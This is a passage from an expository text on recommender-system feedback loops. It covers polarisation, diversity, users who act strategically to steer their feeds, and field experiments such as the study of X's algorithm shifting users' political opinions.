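The third step relies on exploration, which gives every recommendation a nonzero probability. But the argument gives no useful estimate of the time required. With p = 0.01 and 100 users, for example, the lower bound on the probability of getting even one time step right is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Lin and colleagues leave the speed as an open question. Their simulations, with 100 users and 50 creators, polarised within 1,000 time steps in nearly all cases, even though they did not meet some of the theorem's conditions.

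Under biased assimilation, users who see the same random items divide into two camps even when the content is fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that creators alone cause the split. Adaptive creators make the content lose its variety as well, so users in either camp have nothing else to find. In the two-creator illustration, where users follow the linear rule, the content also lost its variety, but the users moved closer together.

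Lin and colleagues found that a more selective recommender preserved more variety. They measured clustering by the average absolute value of the cosine between creators' arrows, which is 1 when all the arrows point in the same or opposite directions. These are their results for a mildly personalised recommender (λ = 1).

| Creators each user could see | Clustering |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 |
| The 20 most relevant | 0.68 |
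| The 10 most relevant | 0.50 |
| Only the most relevant | 0.27 |

For comparison, 50 creators pointing in random directions would score about 0.27, so the narrowest feed kept nearly all of the original variety, although each user saw almost none of it. Filtering out only the content users would dislike didn't help. Nearly everyone ended up in one cluster, presumably because nothing was left to push people apart.

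Creators may change less than this. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models them as partly attached to their initial opinions. If the two creators in the illustration gave their starting point and their audience equal weight, they would stop at 0.5 and −0.5 under the random feed, preserving some variety. Polarisation was also weaker in simulations by Lin and colleagues when some user features were fixed. A platform that tests a new creator on random users but later stops showing that creator to most people doesn't meet the theorem's first condition.

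### One person's variety and everyone's

The narrow feeds in the table kept creators varied by showing each user similar content. The reverse can also happen. Suppose one person reads books A and B and another reads C and D. If a recommender gets both to read A, B and C, each person reads three books instead of two, but together they read three different books instead of four. Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox.

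In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) looked for it in simulations based on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020 and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users from 2006 to 2008. They ran eight standard recommenders for 24 simulated months and retrained them every month. Simulated users made each choice from the recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently.

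They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. *Individual* diversity is how evenly a person spreads their choices over the items they have consumed. *Collective* diversity is how evenly everyone's combined choices are spread over the whole catalogue.

After 24 months, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often each consumed a clearly more varied selection. On Amazon, following recommendations more often increased individual variety only slightly and reduced collective diversity. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled.

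Individual diversity sometimes increased while users discovered little that was new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, it increased because people spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew, and artists gained almost no new listeners.

Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation over time and found that individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain comes from comparing only the final results. But diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Even when choosing independently, the simulated users favour popular items and things they have consumed before.

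Part of the fall may also be arithmetic, because the measure covers everything a person has consumed so far. Suppose someone with fixed habits buys coffee half of the time and ten other products 5% of the time each. After four purchases, they might have bought coffee twice and two other products once each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17. In the long run, the same habits give 0.41. On Last.fm, individual consumption became less varied over time, but the recommenders still made it more varied than it was for users who ignore the recommendations.

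## Users who change their behaviour to steer the recommender

In the models so far, users don't try to control their feed, and their clicks depend only on what they want and what they see. In practice, many people know that a click affects what they will see next. Some act as a second controller in the loop by clicking on things they dislike, or ignoring things they like, to get a better feed.

### Pilots adapt to their aircraft

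Aviation engineers met a similar problem. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote a writer who argued before the Second World War that a designer must know something about both the airplane and its pilot, because both determine how the airplane moves in flight.

Researchers studied the pilot's part with tracking tasks. A person watches an error on a screen, such as the distance between a marker and a moving target, and uses a stick to reduce it. Here the person is the controller and the aircraft is the plant, the reverse of the recommender's loop. In the 1960s, Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that the person and the machine together behave in nearly the same way for many different machines. This is the *crossover model*, which Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) review in *Manual Control Cybernetics*. For a target that stays still, it amounts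 to

de/dt = −ω·e(t − τ).

The error e shrinks at a rate proportional to what it was τ seconds ago, where τ is the delay before the pilot's reaction takes effect. The crossover frequency ω measures how strongly the pilot and the aircraft together correct an error.

The equation stays the same because pilots adjust how they respond to suit what the stick controls. If the stick sets the marker's speed, they move the stick in proportion to the error. If it sets the marker's acceleration, they also react to how fast the error is changing.

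The loop is stable as long as ωτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With τ = 0.3 seconds and ω = 3 per second, ωτ is 0.9. If the aircraft becomes twice as sensitive to the stick, a real pilot roughly halves the stick movements, and ω stays near 3. An engineer who treated the pilot's measured behaviour in the first aircraft as fixed would instead expect ω to double, which would raise ωτ to 1.8 and make the aircraft swing more and more widely.

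*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) models this adjustment mathematically. Its simulated pilot adapts so that pilot and aircraft together follow the crossover model.

According to Mulder and colleagues, the model is reliable only for well-trained people who react to the present error and can't predict the target. When people can see what is coming, or the target repeats itself, they start to plan, and many different strategies could explain the same movements. Mulder and colleagues therefore think the theory describes an exceptional kind of manual control.

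People who use a feed are closer to the difficult case because they can plan ahead and don't share a single task such as keeping an error small. The studies of strategic users described below have not found a regularity like the crossover model.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know the engineer's mistake from the *Lucas critique*. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that parameters estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. For example, firms may hire more during a burst of inflation if they mistake higher prices for higher demand. If a government tries to exploit this by creating inflation every year, firms come to expect it and the extra hiring disappears.

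*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) argues that when people act strategically, their reaction to a recommendation depends on the algorithm behind it as well as on the recommendation itself. Developers who train software on its users' data commonly assume that only the recommendation matters. In the notation used here, the reaction y = g(x, u) needs a third input for strategic users, their beliefs about the recommender. A new algorithm could therefore change the clicks even if it showed the same content to a person with the same tastes.

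*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that watching it will fill her feed with cats. As an illustration, suppose the video is worth 1 to her now. If she watches it, the next ten videos will be cat videos worth 0.6 each, instead of a mixture worth 0.8 each. Watching gains her 1 now but loses her 2 later, so she skips it. If she believed that the recommender counted only likes, she would watch the video without pressing the like button, even though her taste for cats was the same.

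Retraining guarantees that assume a bound on users' responses still apply, but the bound must include strategic responses. Strategic behaviour is a worse problem for estimating α, β and γ from clicks, because an analyst who sees this viewer skip cat videos under one algorithm and watch them under another would wrongly conclude that her taste had changed.

### An experiment with a music player

To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player always chose songs at random, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what the researchers told participants.

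The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

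Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. The group given no information fell in between, about three ratings away from each. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about themselves.

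Cen and colleagues reject the possible objection that people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, as someone might who took "the algorithm counts likes" as a request for likes. They point out that the expectation of recommendations affected clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned. People who heard about listening time also gave fewer ratings, although nobody had asked them to.

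Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the two treatments reinforced each other, which they call surprising. If people use information about the algorithm to get better recommendations, that information should matter most to those who expect recommendations. People may have brought habits from other platforms, or those who expected something in return may simply have put in more effort. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour depends on what people believe about an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they calculate the consequences of each click.

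The differences between participants fit the strategic account somewhat better. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 ratings among people who used music recommenders more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others. Frequent users have more to gain from a well-trained recommender. People over 35 responded about as much as younger people, though more through ratings and less through quick skips.

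Users who try to steer the recommender could mislead a platform that compares a new algorithm with an old one. If the new algorithm gets more likes, its users may be happier, or they may like its choices less and be pressing the button more often to correct it.

### What people report, and whether it works

In a survey after the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because the question suggested examples and because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the strategic share.

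The answers show that a single click may reveal little about what a user likes. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Some people used private browsing or kept several accounts. One clicked "like" on things they didn't enjoy on YouTube, to stay unpredictable.

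Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60% said they acted to influence their future feed. About 21% did so by watching what they wanted more of, and 17% through explicit signals such as likes and follows. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record their activity. The participants were older than typical TikTok users and came from a website for paid online tasks, where people may know more than average about how software learns from them.

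Neither survey shows that these efforts succeed. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's official controls with more than 20,000 volunteers, who used a browser extension to reject videos. For a control group, the extension's button sent nothing to YouTube. Compared with that group, "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" about 12%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube may have changed these controls since.

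If a feedback button has little effect on recommendations, people have a reason to steer the recommender through what they watch instead. That makes viewing data harder to interpret, because people may skip videos they would enjoy in order to change later recommendations. Explicit feedback lets them ask for different content without giving up those videos. Haupt and colleagues point out that a platform can therefore interpret this feedback without allowing for strategic viewing.

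Deliberate clicking could reverse the feed of the click-counting recommender from the single-user case. The reader there had an anchor of 0.3, but their opinion was stuck at −0.30. They had been shown 950 articles against a policy and clicked on 65% of them, and 50 in favour and clicked on 35%. Suppose the reader now ignores every article against and clicks on every article in favour. After 300 more recommendations, about 285 of them against and 15 in favour, both kinds have a click share of 50%, and the share for articles in favour is about to become the higher one. If the reader keeps clicking this way until their opinion has adjusted to the new feed, it will settle at 0.60.

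The reader has moved to the other equilibrium, which is closer to the anchor but still 0.30 away from it. The move took hundreds of insincere reactions and an accurate idea of how the recommender counts clicks.

### Refusing to click

A simpler strategy is to ration one's clicks. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study it with a version of the anchored rule in which content has an influence only if the user clicks on it. After a click, the opinion follows the usual rule. Without one, it moves back towards the anchor, as it does when the content stops:

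x(t+1) = (αx0 + βx(t))/(α + β).

The user wants to enjoy the content and also to keep their original opinion. They divide time into blocks, click on everything in the first part of each block, and ignore everything in the rest. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare three policies while the platform keeps showing the same content:

- A *fixed* user always clicks, and their opinion settles at (αx0 + γu)/(α + γ), as before.
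- A *decreasing* user divides the number of clicks by the same factor after each block until none are left, and returns to x0.
- An *adaptive* user checks their opinion at the end of each block and clicks less in the next one if it has drifted too far from x0.

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, γ = 0.2, an anchor x0 of −1 and content fixed at 1, each click changes the drift D = x − x0 to 0.3D + 0.4, and each refusal changes it to 0.375D. The illustrative table uses blocks of eight steps. The decreasing user halves their clicks with each new block, and the adaptive user makes one fewer click in the next block whenever a block ends with a drift of 0.1 or more.

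| Policy | Clicks per block in the long run | Opinion at the end of a block | Furthest opinion from the anchor during a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Decreasing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Adaptive | 6 | −0.92 | −0.43 |

The adaptive user keeps three-quarters of the clicks, but the drift is within the tolerance only at the moment of checking, when it is 0.08. Within each block, six clicks move the opinion to −0.43, and two refusals bring it back in time for the next check. Averaged over the block, the drift is 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the fixed user.

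The way drift is measured affects which policy looks best. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score a user by the average benefit from clicks minus the drift at the end of the period, with a weight on each. If each click is worth 1 and the weights are equal, the adaptive user scores 0.33 in the long run, the fixed user 0.21 and the decreasing user 0. If the score used the average drift instead, the adaptive user would score 0.16 and the fixed user would score highest.

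Checking more often would not help this user stay within 0.1, because a single click from the anchor moves the opinion by 0.4. The user could stay within the tolerance at every step only by never clicking.

### What the user has to know

The adaptive policy requires the user to know both their present opinion and their original one. Someone whose opinion has changed gradually may not notice the change, or may think they always held their present view. If people construct some of their preferences when asked, they may have no stored original to compare with.

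The policy also depends on preferences recovering quickly. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that α is at least as large as β, so each refusal removes at least half of the drift. With α = γ = 0.01 and β = 0.98, it would take about 68 refusals in a row to remove half. In the chatbot experiment on basic income, a side test suggested that half of an effect on opinions faded in about four weeks. At that rate, skipping a few posts would do little, and the user would need to take breaks lasting weeks.

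The assumption that unclicked content has no influence is just as important. Rossi and colleagues assumed instead that every headline influences the reader, clicked or not. If they are right, refusing to click protects the reader only when it leads the recommender to show something else.

The mathematical results assume that the content is fixed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also simulated a platform that tried a random item every 18 steps and otherwise repeated the item that had earned it the highest reward. A new item could suddenly pull the user's opinion in another direction, and the adaptive user then clicked less. But this platform looks only for content that gets a better reaction. They leave a platform that adjusts to the user's changing opinion, among other extensions, for future work.

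### Friends who keep clicking

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds a social network. The weight β now applies to an average of opinions in the user's network, which may include the user's own. Users click at random with some probability, and a reactive user divides that probability by a fixed factor each time their drift reaches the tolerance.

One user reacts in this way while everyone else always clicks, and the platform shows everybody the same item. If constant clicking would push the reactive user beyond the tolerance, their click probability falls to zero with probability 1. The argument is by contradiction:

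1. Suppose the click probability stopped falling at some positive level.
2. The user would then sooner or later click many times in a row, since any run of clicks with a fixed positive chance eventually occurs.
3. A long enough run pushes the drift past the tolerance, which triggers another cut.

The user therefore never reaches a comfortable level of use, unlike the adaptive user in the table, who settled at six clicks per block. This is because random clicking always produces another long run eventually, and the model's rule is that the user never raises the click probability again. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh suggest studying users who do raise it.

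Even a user who has stopped clicking doesn't return to the anchor. Suppose everybody has an anchor of −1, with the same weights as before, and the user listens only to others (an illustration). The others settle at −0.43. The user who quit settles at

0.625 × (−1) + 0.375 × (−0.43) ≈ −0.79.

Users who steer the recommender have a drift of 0.21, more than a third of other users' drift. With a tolerance of 0.1, they would still be outside it after years without clicking on anything. In a simulation of 10,000 connected users who all followed the reactive policy, the final spread of opinions was close to what social influence alone would have produced.

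The proof assumes that the reactive user has no influence on anyone else. This is reasonable for one person in a large network, but if many people reacted, their friends would drift less too, which would in turn reduce their own drift.

### Leaving the platform

A user can leave the recommender by reducing their click probability to zero or by deleting the app. Deleting the app also removes the influence of headlines they would have seen without clicking. Their opinion then returns to its anchor, if it has one, except for the influence of friends.

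When users leave a platform, its feed can appear to cause less preference drift than it does. Suppose a feed would shift the preferences of 50 users by 0.6 and another 50 by 0.1, an average of 0.35. If 40 of the first group notice and leave, the average among the remaining 60 is 0.18. The drift measured by the platform would fall by about half, although the feed's effect on each user who sees it has not changed. To avoid this error, researchers have to keep measuring the people who left.

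The possibility that users will leave can also restrain a platform. For a reader anchored at 0 with α = γ, the click-counting recommender causes a drift of 0.45 at an exploration rate ε of 0.05. If this reader would leave at a drift of 0.3, a platform that knew this would raise ε to slightly above 0.20, which keeps the average drift just below the limit. It would then get about 9 more clicks per 100 articles than a random feed, instead of about 20 more. The threat of leaving limits the drift only if the reader notices it, and gives the platform no reason to reduce the drift further.

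### A game with the platform

In that example the platform anticipates what the user will do. When the user also anticipates what the platform will do, the natural tool is game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Haupt and colleagues model such a game in three steps. The platform first commits to a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations. A new user, who knows the rule, then chooses what to watch from a mixture of content during a trial period. Finally, the platform applies the rule. The platform and the user have the same goal, which is for the user to enjoy the content. Tastes are fixed, so the model has no involuntary preference change.

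A *naive* platform assumes that what users watch in the trial reflects what they like. In the main example, the trial contains equal amounts of majority, mainstream and minority content. Suppose majority users like all of the majority content, 90% of the mainstream content and none of the minority content. Minority users like 90% of the mainstream content, 90% of the minority content and none of the majority content. The platform recommends minority content to anyone who watched some of it, or who watched nothing from the other two categories. It recommends majority content to everyone else.

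A minority user who honestly watches whatever they like has about a 19% chance of ending up with majority content, because they may happen to watch something mainstream and nothing from the minority category. If they avoid the mainstream, that chance is zero. Watching a liked item is worth 1, and the future counts twice as much as the trial:

honest viewing: 0.60 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 2.05,

avoiding the mainstream: 0.30 + 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 2.10.

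The minority user gives up half of the enjoyment in the trial to make sure the platform identifies them as a minority user. Majority users have no reason to change their behaviour. In the platform's data, the two groups have nothing in common, although both like most mainstream content.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch minority content they don't enjoy. That doesn't follow in this example, because a user who has avoided everything else is already certain to get minority content. Watching content they don't enjoy could help these users under a rule that required more evidence. Some of the TikTok users in Haupt and colleagues' survey said they did something similar.

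A proof for a population of two types shows that when users of one type distort their viewing, they would do at least as well if none of them did. Each person's exaggeration makes the platform's picture of the group more extreme, and the others then have to match it. Recommending mainstream content to everyone would give both groups 90% of the highest possible enjoyment in the final step, without any distortion.

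One proposed remedy is an automatic private mode, in which the platform promises to ignore the viewing of certain content. Minority users could then watch mainstream content freely, though the platform would have less information for telling the groups apart. The promise works only if users believe it. The platform can also design its rule to anticipate strategic viewing, but it then needs to know what people really like, and most of its data come from people who may be acting strategically.

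### Two meanings of equilibrium

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The definition doesn't cover how the players reached it or whether they would return to it after a disturbance. A controlled system does return to a stable equilibrium after a small disturbance, even if nobody is satisfied with it.

The reader stuck at −0.30 was at a stable equilibrium, at least on average, as long as they clicked normally. But if they prefer the other feed and are willing to give 300 insincere reactions to get it, −0.30 is not an equilibrium of the game.

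In Haupt and colleagues' model, the platform chooses its rule only once, but real users and recommenders both keep learning. Suppose a user wants 30% of their feed to be cooking videos, and the platform tries to match whatever share their behaviour suggests. If the feed is at 30% and their behaviour also suggests 30%, neither the user nor the platform has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium of the game.

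Now let the feed slip to 32%. The user believes that the feed moves a tenth of the way towards their signals each week, so they skip enough cooking videos to look like someone who wants only 12%. If the feed really does move a tenth of the way, it returns to 30%. But if it moves a quarter of the way, it falls to 27%. The user then watches as if they wanted 57%, and the feed rises to 34.5%. In general, if the user believes that the feed moves a fraction b of the way and it actually moves a fraction a, each round multiplies the error by

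1 − a/b.

The loop is stable only if a is less than twice b. Beyond that, the swings grow until the user can't exaggerate any further. The equilibrium of the game is at 30% in every case, and whether the loop stays near it depends on how well the user understands the recommender. A platform could destabilise a loop that had worked well by making its feed respond faster without telling anyone.

In practice, users guess how the recommender works, though the models in this section mostly assume that they understand it. Haupt and colleagues asked participants which video they would watch to get more sport in their feed. Most chose a video about beard-cutting in one scenario and a video about weight loss in another. More than half explained their choices in terms of what men and women traditionally watch. If enough people acted on that guess, a recommender trained on their behaviour would learn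 to associate beards with sport, making the guess correct.

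## What experiments on real feeds show

A model of the loop needs quantities that are hard to measure, such as how strongly an anchor pulls or what users believe about the algorithm. Researchers can run a field experiment without knowing these quantities, by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users, leaving other users' feeds alone, and later comparing the two groups. The results can test a model's predictions about the direction, size, speed and reversibility of preference drift.

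### What the anchored rule predicts

Suppose two people have the same opinion, the same anchor and a fixed feed whose average position is u₁. One of them switches to a feed that averages u₂. Under the anchored linear rule, the difference between their opinions after T steps is

D(T) = (γ/(α + γ)) · (u₂ − u₁) · (1 − β^T).

The starting opinion and the anchor cancel out, and switching the other way only changes the sign of u₂ − u₁. Switching an algorithm on for seven weeks should therefore have an equal and opposite effect to switching it off for seven weeks, even for people whose opinions had not settled beforehand.

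A feed that responds to the user breaks this symmetry by making recovery faster than drift. If the algorithm's content follows the user's opinion with slope k, the opinion's remaining distance to its new level is multiplied by β + γk at each step while the algorithm is on, and by β when the feed is fixed. For example, with α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and k = 1, an opinion moves 68% of the way to its new level in the seven steps after the algorithm is switched on, and 92% of the way back in the seven steps after it is switched off.

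### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed called "For you". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September.

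Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which was the default. The experiment therefore tested switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. The table gives averages at the end of the experiment, in per cent.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
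|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. This is preference drift as defined at the start, relative to a chronological feed, although in political opinions rather than taste in posts. Engagement also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations.

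Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. The anchored rule predicts a shift of −0.12 on the index, but the estimate was +0.02. The reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04, so a full reversal is far outside the plausible range. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the asymmetry their most striking finding and said they had not expected it (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

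Some outcomes didn't change in either trial, including life satisfaction and a combined measure of partisanship and *affective polarisation*, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimate for the combined measure was −0.004 standard deviations, with an implied margin of error of about 0.04. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers, Roland Hodler, works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

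The two trials involved different people, so the experiment did not test whether switching the algorithm on and then off again reverses its effect on the same person. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and still found the asymmetry. They acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

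In the table, people who had used the algorithm for only seven weeks had roughly the same views as people who had used it all along. If the groups were otherwise alike, opinions would have settled within seven weeks, which makes it more puzzling that they didn't return after people switched the algorithm off. But the researchers randomly assigned people only within each pair of columns, and they asked about policy and current events only once, so the experiment can't show how opinions moved from week to week.

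### Did opinions move towards the content?

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. A language model labelled the posts. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common, liberal posts 1.0 point more common, and posts by political activists 5.9 points more common. Posts by news organisations made up 11% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% of the other feed.

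The direction of the shift fits a rule in which content pulls users' views towards it. It fits less well with the idea that recommenders push everyone further towards their own side, which would have moved Democrats left and Republicans right and raised polarisation. The algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly, but it also raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

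Democrats saw the larger increase, so the linear rule predicts a larger shift for them. Yet the effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This looks more like a rule in which people discount content far from their own position. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Also, very few Democrats thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, so partial shifts on that question would have been hard to detect.

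The size of the shift is also hard to explain with the linear rule. On an illustrative scale where conservative posts score 1, liberal posts −1 and all others 0, the ranking raised the feed's average position by only about 0.02. If opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations equals about 0.07. Under the linear rule, an opinion can't move further than the feed does, even without an anchor, so the ranking alone would account for less than a third of the shift.

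Counting posts is a crude way to measure influence, because an activist's post may persuade more than a news report. But more than the ranking changed in people's feeds.

### The follow list as a slow state

Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, switching the algorithm on also increased following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on following of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed.

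A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so changing who a user follows changes that feed too. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm with those of people who had stayed chronological. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the first group (2.6 to 15.5), a difference that did not exist before the experiment. The new follows moved the feed by 0.09 on the scale used above, over four times as much as the ranking did, if the share of liberal posts stayed the same.

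In control terms, the follow list is part of the state, because predicting what a person will see and think next requires knowing it. A model with x alone leaves it out. To add it, let F be the average position of the accounts a user follows. The chronological feed then shows u = F and the algorithmic feed u = F + b, where b is the extra lean from ranking. While the algorithm is on, the list moves a fraction r of the way towards a limit F_max at each step:

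F(t+1) = F(t) + r(F_max − F(t)).

When the algorithm is off, the list does not change. The illustration below uses weekly steps, α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7, an anchor of 0, b = 0.1, r = 0.2 and F_max = 0.3. The user and the list both start at 0.

| Model | Opinion after 7 weeks with the algorithm | Opinion after 7 more weeks without it |
|---|---|---|
| List never changes | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| List changes | 0.126 | 0.119 |

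Nearly all of the drift disappears within seven weeks without the list but remains with it, even though the user's opinion responds to content in exactly the same way. A researcher who fitted the one-variable rule to the second row would conclude that the user had no anchor.

For someone who has used the algorithm for years, switching it off removes only b. In this example, their opinion falls by 0.046 in seven weeks, compared with a rise of 0.126 for a new user. The example would reproduce the near-zero effect on X only if almost all of the algorithm's influence passed through the list.

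With the algorithm off, a change to the list of accounts a user follows is multiplied by 1 at every step, so it stays the same size. Each possible list has its own equilibrium opinion, and a nudge permanently moves the user from one equilibrium to another. If users undid 1% of the change each week by unfollowing accounts, half of it would remain after 69 weeks, and no experiment of a few months would detect the gradual return to the original list.

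Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists only once, after the trial, so they could compare groups but not track how each person's list changed. The lists explain the asymmetry well, but lasting memories of persuasive posts could have the same effect. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and restore the original follow list for a random half of them. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, it would show that the follow list preserves the drift.

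### Switching off on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election and moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

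This matches the "off" result on X, and follow lists or friendships formed under the algorithm could explain both results. But the linear rule doesn't clearly predict a shift here. A feed with more politics from both sides has the same average position as before, so u₂ − u₁ may have been close to zero on a left–right scale even though the feeds looked very different.

Related experiments in the same collaboration had similar results. Neither showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources nor showing them fewer reshared posts changed their political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess.

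In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment's comparison group would then have had an algorithm that promoted less misinformation than usual, so switching it off would have removed less than it might at another time. This limits what the experiment can show about Meta's ordinary feed, but the null result still holds for the two feeds that people actually had, which differed substantially.

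Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter when they warn that any platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling researchers. Their own experiment on X has the same weakness. Still, experiments run independently of the platform are rare. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, says that experiments on platform features usually need the company's cooperation and seldom get it.

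Leaving a platform removes the influence of both the follow list and the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation experiments have found political effects where switching off the algorithm did not. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered Trump's net support, though that result missed the study's preset significance threshold. This difference would be expected if the follow list keeps supplying content after the algorithm is switched off, but deactivation also removes friends' posts, advertisements and the time spent on the app.

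### One week of reranked posts

Another approach is to leave the platform's algorithm running and rearrange its output. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with a browser extension on X in July and August 2024, and reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans. The feed changes lasted seven days, after three days of baseline measurement.

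In one trial, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), inside the feed and in a survey the day after the trial.

| Trial | Users | Change in warmth, inside the feed (95% interval) | Change in warmth, survey afterwards (95% interval) |
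|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Both effects are in the direction the linear rule predicts, and they are almost equal in size, although the changes in exposure were not. The rule predicts that a 23% increase would have about a quarter of the effect of a 91% reduction, or roughly −0.5 in the final survey. That value lies within the interval for the second trial, so the results don't contradict the rule. The inserted posts may also have been stronger than the ones that people would otherwise have missed.

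Seeing more hostile posts and seeing fewer had equal and opposite effects, but this doesn't show that the effect is reversible. No participant saw more hostile posts first and then fewer, and Piccardi and colleagues did not measure whether the change lasted beyond the following day.

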